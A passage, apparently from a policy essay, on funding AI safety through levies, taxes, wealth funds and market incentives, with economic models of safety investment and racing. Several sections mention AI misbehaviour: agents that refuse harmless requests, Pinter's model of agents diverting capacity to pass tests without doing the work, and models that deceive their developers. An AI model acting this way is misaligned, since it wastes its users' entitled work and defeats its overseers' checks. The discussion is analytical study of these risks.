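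Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people pose a limited threat to humanity's survival because they would struggle to build up independent power or run a secret laboratory. By the time AI is vastly more capable, researchers will probably have worked out good general methods for aligning it. In between, automation may advance much faster in some fields than in others. Earlier, progress in automating research depends on people, so no field can get too far ahead. Later, AI can automate everything, so the balance between fields depends on how people divide the compute.

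He also thinks that capability research is likely to pull ahead first because its success is easier to measure, while good safety research may require judgment on questions that nobody can test yet. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry and suggest that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. But the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that capability research has a similar problem. The agents found open-ended AI research too hard even though it was not specifically about safety, so the gap may be smaller than Cotton-Barratt fears.

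The later fall in the safety tax is less certain. In the comments, Will Aldred gave a superintelligence only a 30 or 40 per cent chance of having enough philosophical competence to avoid disaster, unless its developers worked hard on it. Cotton-Barratt replied that a weaker skill would be enough to build safe successors, namely reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet. He expects developers to train for this skill because it is useful in many other tasks, but says he is not very confident in his overall picture.

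If he is right, the safety share should be able to rise quickly during the dangerous period and fall again later. He recommends political work now, so that laboratories and countries can agree to a high tax when they need to, and developing AI tools for safety research and negotiation early. A country that waits until capability research is ten times as productive may have only months to raise its safety share from 20 to 56 per cent.

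### What safety costs in capability

The alignment tax is a narrower idea. It is the performance, compute or time a developer loses by making a particular system safer. If safety training lowers a model's success rate on customers' tasks from 80 to 78 per cent, and 5 per cent more training compute would restore it, the tax is either the two percentage points or the extra compute.

In OpenAI's well-known work on learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. When Ouyang and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3 in 2022, the model got worse at some standard language tests. Mixing some of the original training material back in removed much of the loss. The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the compute that had gone into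 GPT-3.

In a more recent study, Chen and colleagues tested whether each safety method harmed a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the safety failures studied. For three of these, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed this check, while the AI agents found methods that did both for all seven. The capability lost in making a model safer therefore depends partly on how long someone searches for a method that does little harm, and automation makes that search cheaper.

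However, a method could pass the check and still impose a tax. It failed only if the new model's range of statistical uncertainty lay entirely below the old model's. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model could drop from 60 to 54 per cent and still pass. The check also left out other abilities, such as writing code.

For AI agents that use computers, the tax often takes the form of refusing harmless requests. An agent that refuses everything is safe but useless. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several recent attempts to avoid unnecessary refusals. One method trains an agent both to refuse harmful requests and to complete harmless tasks. Another teaches it to ask the user before doing anything sensitive, which takes some of the user's time but still allows the task to be completed. Most of this research involves agents with a fixed set of clearly defined tools, so the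 tax may be higher for agents that operate a computer as a person does.

The human work required may also be falling. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, and the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the experiment with the early Opus 4.8, about 2,400 training examples were enough to come close to the released model. This comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because those examples targeted only ten failures. Still, if the result holds more widely, the main work in fixing a known failure will soon be designing a test for it.

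### When safety work makes models more capable

Sometimes the tax is negative. Training AI systems on human feedback began largely as a way to make them do what people want, and it also made them much better products. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

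This is the standard example of a spillover from safety to capability. People disagree about whether it reduced the overall danger. Some think it did, because models now follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. Critics reply that it made AI profitable sooner, which brought in money for more powerful systems. Nobody can settle this without knowing how soon companies would have found another way to make their models useful.

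The effect of safety research is also hard to measure because gains in general capability can improve safety too. In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rose closely in line with general capability and training compute. A model that knows more will, for example, score higher on a test about common misconceptions. A company could then present a larger model's results as progress on safety, a practice the study called "safetywashing".

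One way to correct for this is to estimate how much of a model's safety improvement its gain in capability would predict. Suppose past models gained 1.1 points on a safety test for every point of general capability. If a new model is 10 points more capable and its safety score rises from 60 to 72, the capability gain alone would predict a score of 71. Perhaps only one of the 12 points came from better safety work, and a body that paid for the other 11 would be rewarding capability research.

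Researchers have since designed tests that separate the two better. MASK, a 2025 test by another team that included Ren, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after safety training, so the gains could not have come from using a larger or newer model.

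Spillovers also affect which work a safety fund should pay for. Companies have a commercial reason to develop safety methods that improve their products, such as training on human feedback, so public money may replace what they would have spent anyway. Public money probably adds more where safety work brings its developer no extra sales, as with tests for rare disasters or research on supervising systems that people can't fully understand. Such work is also less likely to speed up capability gains as a side effect.

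### What to buy first

Money and compute are easy to exchange for each other, and compute is becoming easier to turn into fixes for known failures. Turning money into experienced researchers and trusted institutions is slow, and access to the most advanced models depends on their developers or the law. Money can shorten some experiments, but it cannot make up for a year in which nobody trained supervisors or designed tests.

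A company can also move a safety team to capability work far faster than it can rebuild one. If a rule let companies suspend safety spending in a bad year and double it the next, they would therefore lose safety capacity even if their average spending stayed the same.

Spending should start with the inputs that are slow to build up, such as senior researchers, even though the early results will look expensive. If an organisation with 100 senior researchers can increase their number by at most a quarter each year, it will have about 305 after five years. If it starts three years late, it will have only about 156 by then, and a larger budget will not make up the difference.

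## Taxes, levies and public funds

Hiring and training people early requires early funding, but the best-known AI developers still report losses, so a government that wants to pay for safety out of the gains from automation has to choose carefully what to tax. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sets out the choices for American lawmakers. Ten of the taxes fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The other five are changes to general taxes, such as higher taxes on capital gains.

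Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Five profitable companies that sell AI infrastructure or distribute AI products (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That is about 70 times what 1 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would bring in.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are arguing about which tax to adopt before they have said what it should achieve. For AI safety, a tax could raise money or make dangerous work more expensive, and a tax that does one well may do the other badly.

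### What a government could tax

| What the government taxes | Who pays first | What the tax discourages | How companies might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit or rent | Profitable AI companies and their suppliers | Investment, if the tax takes more than rent | Moving profits abroad, inflating costs |
| Revenue | Sellers of AI services | Sales with thin margins | Selling from abroad, bundling AI with other products |
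| Tokens | Developers and firms that run models | Heavy use of AI | Redefining tokens, buying from foreign providers |
| Chips, computing power or electricity | Data centre operators | Building data centres in the country | Building them elsewhere |
| Automated labour | Employers | Replacing workers with machines | Starting new firms that never employed the workers |
| Company shares | Existing shareholders | Raising new capital | Moving the company, staying below the size limit |

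The company that pays a tax may not bear its cost. Suppose Tallis, the invented invoicing firm, has to pay 5 per cent of its $100 million revenue. If its customers can't switch to another supplier, it can raise its prices by slightly more than 5 per cent and lose nothing. If competition from untaxed rivals stops it from raising prices, its profit falls from $25 million to $20 million. Tallis would still stay in business, because its owners will keep their money in the firm as long as it makes at least $16 million. But a 10 per cent tax would reduce the profit to $15 million, and they would eventually invest elsewhere.

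Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and many companies charge by the token. They are a poor unit for a tax because each company decides how to divide text into tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), raises the same problem with robots, asking what counts as one.

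A fixed charge per token would also become a larger share of the price as prices fall. If a million tokens cost $10, a tax of 10 cents is 1 per cent of the price. If the price drops to 5 cents, the same tax is 200 per cent. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, claims that prices fell about 200-fold in each of two years. Even if the true fall was much smaller, lawmakers would have to keep revising the charge.

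Representative Greg Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, avoids both problems by taxing value. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that this would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without paying the developer, so for those models the bill taxes companies that use them to cut workforce costs. Applying the tax this way would require proving why a company cut those costs.

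Taxes on automated labour have a similar problem. An inspector could count the jobs lost when Tallis's customers dismissed their clerks, but a new firm that buys Tallis's software on its first day has dismissed nobody, even though it does the same work with the same machines.

Taxes on data centres are easier to collect because a building that uses as much electricity as a town can't be hidden, but companies can build the next one in another country. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group, raise this objection to two Senate proposals to end tax breaks for American data centres. The analysts would rather tax the resulting profits. Companies can move profits abroad too, so Windfall Trust, in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, proposes a worldwide tax with higher rates for the most profitable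 companies, which it concedes would need global coordination.

### Why economists prefer to tax rent

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends taxing rent heavily wherever a government can identify it. A 50 per cent tax on Tallis's $9 million of rent takes $4.5 million and leaves the owners with $20.5 million, more than they need to stay. A 50 per cent tax on the whole profit takes $12.5 million and leaves them with less than they need.

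A government can tax rent without calculating it. Under a cash-flow tax, a company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it pays for it, but cannot deduct interest. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent and a company that pays tax on other income invests $100 million. The deduction saves it $50 million, so the government has in effect put up half of the money. A year later, the project returns $108 million and the government takes half of that. The owners have turned $50 million into $54 million, a return of 8 per cent, the same as they would have made without the tax. If the project returns $130 million, they make 30 per cent with or without the tax, so a project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing.

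This works only if the government shares losses as fully as gains, which Korinek and Lockwood consider difficult to put into practice. Sharing losses would also be awkward for a safety fund, because the tax that distorts investment least would cost the public money in the years when safety capacity most needs building. At a rate of 20 per cent, a loss the size of OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 would require the government to pay the company about $4 billion.

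High profits may also be a reward for risk. If investors put $10 million into each of ten companies, nine fail and the tenth returns $110 million, the investors have made only 10 per cent overall, even though the survivor's profit seems like an enormous rent when viewed alone. A government that taxed away most of that profit would discourage people from backing similar companies.

### What changes as labour income shrinks

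A safety fund would also have to compete with public services that are losing their usual source of money. Ramzanali reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a government can raise from a tax on wages, as a share of output, is:

s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. With ε at one half, maximum revenue is 50 per cent of output when workers earn two-thirds of income, about their share today. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the maximum is 18 per cent of output, less than the 25 per cent that all American taxes raise today. If it falls to 5 per cent, the maximum is below 5 per cent. Output would probably be much larger by then, so the government might still collect as many dollars as before, but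 people would also expect more from it.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace taxes on wages mainly with taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. It does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Raising all current US revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

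They also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most of the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Human consumption is then too small a part of the economy to tax, so they suggest taxing the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. In a variant where capital grows fast and people are less willing to postpone consumption, it is about 11 per cent. They assume that people can still collect taxes from AI systems that own nearly everything, which is the kind of control that safety capacity is supposed to preserve.

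Their verdicts on particular instruments follow from these two stages:

| Instrument | Korinek and Lockwood's verdict | Consequence for a safety fund |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Suitable if it falls on final consumers and exempts businesses | Most business use of AI, including all of Tallis's sales, would pay nothing |
| Compute tax | A secondary option now, more important once AI systems own most capital | Little money in the years before AI becomes very powerful |
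| Public wealth fund | Can share the gains without distorting investment | Income grows if AI succeeds, but starts small |
| Windfall clause | Useful as insurance against an uncertain future | Depends on companies volunteering |

The economists want to exempt businesses because taxing what firms use in production changes how they produce. If a clerk costs $100 a day and software that does the same work costs $98, a 5 per cent tax on the software makes the firm choose the clerk, and society pays $2 a day more for the same work. Casar's bill deliberately taxes business use because his office argues that the present tax system rewards companies for automating jobs away. He and the economists disagree about whether the tax would correct an existing distortion or add a new one.

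All of these verdicts treat taxes as a way to raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood state in a footnote that they leave aside the use of taxes to reduce harm from AI, including existential risk. But they accept the standard advice to tax activities that harm other people, so their case against a compute tax does not apply to one that reflects the danger the computing creates. (Korinek also has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which Brookings' *The future of tax policy* discloses.)

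### Windfall clauses and public shares

A windfall clause is a company's promise to donate part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed the best-known version in 2020. It applies to AI companies and measures their profits against the output of the whole world. The promise costs a company little at first, because its profits will probably never get that large.

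Suppose a company promises to donate 20 per cent of any profit above 1 per cent of world output. World output is very roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would donate $60 billion. One with a profit of $100 billion, which would make it one of the most profitable companies in history, would donate nothing. Such a promise could share out the wealth after AI has succeeded, but it would pay for hardly any safety work beforehand. Somebody would also have to enforce it against a company that earned more than most governments collect in taxes.

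A public wealth fund can start sooner. If a government buys $10 billion of AI shares and spends 5 per cent of their value each year, it has $500 million a year to spend, or $5 billion if the shares rise tenfold. This suits a safety fund because its budget would grow when AI advanced quickly, and the danger might be growing then too. But an AI accident can also make share prices collapse just when the fund needs money.

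The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would require every company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI to issue new shares to the government, without payment, until the government owned half of the company. An investor who held 10 per cent of the company before would hold 5 per cent afterwards. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill also covers businesses such as Nvidia, Dell and Tesla, and that it would probably reduce the companies' value.

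In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, a single unexpected levy on existing wealth does not distort investment, since nobody can undo an investment already made. They reject such levies in practice because investors would fear another. The Sanders bill would make further levies certain, because the government would also receive a new share for every share a company issued later.

Suppose a company is worth $200 million after the first levy, with the government and the private owners holding $100 million each. A new investor then puts in $20 million, raising the company's value to $220 million. The government still owns half, now worth $110 million, and the new investor's stake is worth $20 million. That leaves the earlier private owners with $90 million, $10 million less than before. The private owners of a company that needs outside money every year to build data centres would lose far more this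 way than those of a company that pays for its own growth.

The bill would affect safety through votes, not through spending. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares to promote public safety, among other goals, and its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit. A board with such members might refuse to release a dangerous model. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. If a court applied that ban to the pace of development, the commission could not use its votes to slow all the leading laboratories together, even though it held half of each.

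### Where the money would go

| Proposal in Congress, 2026 | What it taxes | What the money is for | Use closest to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June | Shares of AI companies | Payments to everyone, health care, education, housing, the environment | None named, though the commission votes for public safety |
| Casar, August | Tokens or AI revenue | Jobs in child care, elder care, housing and other fields | Jobs in scientific research |
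| Wyden, August (draft) | Receipts of data centre operators | Still open, with priority for people whom AI harms economically | Depends on the final text |
| Salinas, August | Electricity used by data centres | Public lands, housing, waste sites, infrastructure | Cleaning up hazardous waste |
| Kelly, September | Digital advertising, AI use, excess profits | Training, small businesses, unemployment benefits | "Mitigating harms" from the adoption of AI |

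The details of the Kelly bill come from Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and those of the Wyden and Salinas proposals from Leddy. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), another Senate bill, ties its funding to AI infrastructure and would spend it on helping workers through labour-market changes. The uses in the table do not include testing dangerous models or research on keeping AI under control. The vague phrase in Kelly's bill might cover both, but the programmes the bill names are for workers and small businesses.

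The bills may never become law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. By late September, neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor. Casar's had two, and the House of Representatives' record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two committees.

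In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, Casar points out that his tax, like any levy on revenue, would work before AI companies show a profit. The rate would also rise with unemployment, which makes sense for a jobs programme but not for safety, because AI could become much more dangerous in a year when hardly anybody lost a job.

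AI companies have made similar proposals. The findings in the Sanders bill quote OpenAI's plan for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". They also quote Anthropic's suggestion of a sovereign wealth fund, which comes closer to a safety purpose because it is partly meant to "shape the sector's behavior". In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei suggested that perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models could go to the government, which would redistribute it. At OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent revenue, that would be about $3.2 billion a year. A safety body that received a third of it would have more than Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

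Payments to households could absorb almost any sum. Sanders' office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's size from current share prices. The bill lets the government spend 5 per cent of the fund a year, or $350 billion. Sanders has said everyone in America might receive as much as $1,000, which would cost about $340 billion and leave about $10 billion for health care, education, housing and other uses.

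In a 2025 paper on rent-funded basic income, Aran Nayebi estimates how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for an income worth 11 per cent of GDP. AI would need to be very roughly six times as productive as existing automation if the public receives 15 per cent of those profits, or about three times as productive if the public receives a third. The threshold is lower in the second case because the payments would require AI profits equal to 33 per cent of today's GDP, rather than 73 per cent.

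Adding a safety budget of 1 per cent of GDP would raise these figures to 80 and 36 per cent. The safety budget would therefore delay a basic income only slightly, but if the basic income had first claim on the money, there could be nothing left for safety for years.

### A tax on chips

Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models, should pay for safety research. Such a tax would slow AI by making computing more expensive, and it would raise money that the government could spend on safety or on anything else. If the slowdown is valuable, the tax would be worth having even if the government wasted the revenue, and valuable safety research would be worth funding from income tax.

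The two effects also pull against each other. Suppose companies buy $100 billion of chips a year, the government adds a 10 per cent tax, and buyers pay all of it. The result depends on how strongly they respond to the higher price:

| Fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price | Chips bought after the tax, at the old price | Revenue for the government |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $98 billion | $9.8 billion |
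| 1% | $91 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 3% | $75 billion | $7.5 billion |

In the first row, the tax raises almost $10 billion without slowing anyone down. In the last row, it raises a quarter less, and under the square-root formula in Gan's model, a laboratory with a quarter fewer research chips would work about 13 per cent more slowly. Companies that expect to win an enormous market would probably behave as in the first row, at least while investors keep funding them. A chip tax may therefore raise more money than its opponents fear, but slow research less than its supporters hope.

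Even if a chip tax slowed AI development a lot, it would not necessarily make people safer. The tax raises the cost of safety experiments and customer service as much as the cost of capability research, and a slower laboratory spends longer at each dangerous stage. The government could refund the tax on chips used for safety, but then companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety work. Companies could also put the chips in a country without the tax, and the government would lose both the revenue and the chance to inspect them.

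*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, gives two motives for such taxes, slowing the rise of AI and replacing lost taxes on wages, and argues that both overlook the economic cost. If the only aim is to raise money, Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning favors taxing any rent that chip makers earn because they have few rivals, since this wouldn't make anyone produce or buy fewer chips. Taxing the chips themselves makes sense only if the goal is for companies to use fewer of them.

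A tax meant to reduce harm should be set by the size of that harm, so it may raise more or less money than safety projects need. If companies bought 5 million chips a year and each chip added $2,000 of expected damage to other people, the tax should be $2,000 per chip and would raise $10 billion a year. The safety projects worth funding might cost $3 billion or $30 billion.

### Should the law bind the money to safety?

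According to a paper whose abstract appears on TaxProf Blog, AI taxes can do more than correct harm, and one of their purposes is to pay for regulators. A legislature could do this through earmarking, which means requiring by law that a tax's revenue go only to one purpose. Supporters of AI safety might want earmarking because safety would often lose an open contest for money. Each of the bills in Congress would benefit people who can vote and campaign, such as displaced workers or people who need housing, but a safety programme has no such group behind it.

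Earmarked money is also more predictable. An institute that knows its income for the next ten years can train junior researchers, while one that depends on a yearly vote may hesitate to hire people it might not be able to keep. This is a serious advantage in a field where experienced people are the scarcest resource.

However, earmarking fixes a fund's share of revenue before anyone knows how much money it will need. If AI revenue triples, the fund receives three times as much money whether or not there are good projects to spend it on. If a price war reduces revenue, the fund shrinks, even though competition may have made developers more careless.

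A legislature can also take the money back without breaking the law, by cutting an agency's general funding. Suppose a testing agency receives $200 million a year from the general budget and a new levy brings it another $300 million. If the legislature then cuts the general funding by $150 million, the agency has $350 million instead of $500 million, and half of the levy has in effect paid for something else.

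Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and such fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Congress foresaw that it might be tempted to cut its own contribution, so the agency may collect the fees only if spending from general funds on reviews stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. A law creating an AI safety levy could include almost the same condition.

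The drug fees have lasted for more than thirty years partly because they fund faster reviews, which let companies sell their drugs sooner. The agency negotiates targets for its review speed with the industry every five years, and critics worry that an agency in this position starts to treat the companies as its customers. AI developers that need no approval before they release a model would gain nothing from a better-funded examiner, so they would have more reason to oppose the fee.

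A levy can raise money without achieving its purpose, as happened with the American fee for nuclear waste. From 1983, power companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or about $750 million a year, towards a permanent store for used fuel. The government never opened one, and after a court ruling it stopped collecting the fee in 2014. The fund has since grown to more than $40 billion, mostly through interest. The law reserved the money for waste storage, but politicians did not agree on a site. The Salinas bill would charge data centres ten times as much per kilowatt-hour and raise an estimated $1.76 billion a year. If a safety fund of that size lacked researchers, or permission to examine the leading models, much of its money might also go unspent.

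The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, sets its fees according to its budget. Congress decides how much the commission may spend, in recent years around $900 million, and the law requires the commission to recover most of this from the companies it licenses. When the commission needs more inspectors, the fees go up. This matches income to the work better than a fixed percentage does, but it exposes the commission's budget to political pressure every year.

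For AI, Congress might set a budget of $1.5 billion for testing and safety research and divide the bill among companies in proportion to revenue. If only OpenAI and Anthropic paid, Anthropic would owe about $940 million and OpenAI about $560 million based on their third-quarter figures, or 1.4 per cent of each company's revenue. If their revenue doubled and the budget stayed the same, the rate would fall to 0.7 per cent, even though the danger might have grown. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum rate of 1 per cent and letting Congress charge more when the work requires it. Any money that the safety bodies could not yet spend well would go into a reserve, with a deadline for spending or returning it.

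## What companies and their owners pay without a levy

Companies already have some reason to pay for safety themselves, and a levy would be unnecessary if that reason were strong enough. Customers who lose money when a chatbot misbehaves will pay more for one that misbehaves less, so a developer can earn back part of what it spends on safety. Some owners of AI companies have also promised to give away much of their wealth.

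### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety a market would buy in this way. In one example, several travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the company that built the model (the provider) loses nothing directly.

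The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training based on its own data if it wants to, and competes with the others for customers. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they agree to a higher fee. An agency's cost per sale is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own. The cost of accidents is b, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general training helps an agency less than training on its own data. The cost a would remain even with perfect training.

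Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten agencies, β is 1, ρ is one half, and each agency wants 8 units of safety training in total. The provider receives half of what its work saves the agencies. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider stops training when n is 6.25, which is worth 2.5 units to each agency, and each agency adds 5.5 units of its own. Since the model starts with one unit, the provider and agencies together pay for about 60 units. They could reach the same level of safety by paying for 54 if the provider trained until n was 25 and each agency added only 3. The provider stops early because it pays the whole cost of its training but gets only half of the savings.

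In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. Agencies can correct rude answers or bad advice, but they can hardly retrain a model that deceives its own developers. For faults of that kind, the provider's underinvestment would probably make the product less safe.

Competition among the agencies has two opposite effects on safety spending. An agency with a safer chatbot takes customers from its rivals, so it gains much more than the industry as a whole. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. But more competitors also leave each agency with less business, so the same reduction in accidents per sale is worth less to it. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with moderately similar products and sets the investment of two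 competing agencies at 100.

| Number of agencies | What each agency invests | Best for joint profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Market welfare means profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases. With ten agencies, each invests slightly more than the level that maximizes market welfare, but a third less than each does with two. Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level is probably higher than the one in the last column.

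Regulation can raise these amounts, but a measure aimed at the wrong company may have no effect. The next table again uses the ten agencies that want 8 units each.

| Measure | Safety training behind each chatbot | Who bears the cost at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Provider and agencies |
| Auditors make the provider train four times as much | 8 | Provider |
| The government pays half of the provider's safety costs | 8 | Taxpayers |
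| Auditors require at least 10 units behind each chatbot | 10 | Agencies |
| The government pays half of the agencies' safety costs | 11.3 | Taxpayers |
| Fines make accidents four times as expensive | 16 | Agencies |

In the second and third rows, the provider does more and the agencies cut their training by the same amount. An audit of the provider would raise the total only if it required more than 64 units, when the agencies would add nothing. Tsoy notes that audits and fines need no subsidy but reduce profits, so strict ones may lead agencies to stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but somebody has to fund them.

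The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Within those limits, it is a good argument against spending levy money on faults that annoy paying customers.

### What prices leave out

A travel agency has little reason to pay to reduce a danger that its chatbot creates for everyone else. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* whether prices could still keep such a danger small. The paper considers firms that give AI agents computing capacity. An agent can use the capacity for the firm's work or divert some of it to a task that nobody authorised, such as passing a performance test without writing the software the test was meant to check. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score.

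Prices restrain the agents to some extent. If they all divert capacity, firms have less useful AI and need fewer engineers to work with it, so wages fall. Cheaper engineers make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, and an agent that cares about profit then has a reason to return to work. It stops diverting capacity when:

share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more unit of diversion

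The first term weakens this discipline. In the model, diversion raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, but the agent keeps its score whatever happens. As a disaster becomes more likely, an agent gains less from useful work, so it diverts more.

The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. By his formula, the probability of disaster is then about 14, 83 or 99 per cent, respectively. He chose severe numbers, including a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of income, to show that the same economy can have such different outcomes.

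Owners also install too much AI capacity in the basic version of the model. Each owner ignores that when every firm buys more capacity, wages rise and make useful work less profitable for the agents. Each also treats the risk of disaster as fixed, although their combined purchases increase it. In a numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, while the best amount for society is about 0.86. Measured in wellbeing, the last bit of capacity costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141.

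With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and people need both. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and software agents divert less. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents 0.25 per cent. An extra unit of capacity adds 0.634 units of diversion if it goes to software, but removes 0.021 units if it goes to devices. A small charge makes people better off if it is on software capacity, but worse off if it is on device capacity.

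A regulator who can't tell the two industries apart could charge both equally, which helped in all 27 variants Pinter tried, but only slightly. In the main example, a charge of about 10 per cent of the cost of extra capacity was worth as much as a 0.047 per cent increase in consumption. The exception for devices also disappears if people can easily replace one product with the other.

The result most relevant to a safety share is that society gains if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. Agents divert less, and to a first approximation the firms lose no useful output. This holds only for small changes from what firms would choose, so it supports having a safety share but doesn't determine its size. If firms instead add verification without changing their capacity, society may gain or lose, because the extra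 useful work raises wages and some of the benefit disappears.

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert. Pinter asked four language models for estimates. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and that the yearly probability of a disaster, meaning the loss of at least 5 per cent of output, is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios imply probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. These guesses help show which assumptions matter, but they are not evidence that market discipline works.

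### When a rival may win first

Neither of these models includes a race between AI developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of finishing first but leaves less for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

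They also find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2. A firm that lets its rival win can expect −12. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it first than let its rival do so.

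In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model from Gan's work on compute. In the model, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in the same 18 months as before, with the same 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on speed that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety while the race continued would lower the risk only to 53.6 per cent.

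However, the common rule nearly halts capability research. By Gan's formulas, a laboratory that takes 69 months gives that research only about 0.06 per cent of its compute. It gets there only because its stock of chips doubles every six months, and it is hard to see who would pay for those chips while the models barely improved. The 18 months that racing takes is also not a prediction of the model, because Gan adjusted the strength of competition to produce that figure.

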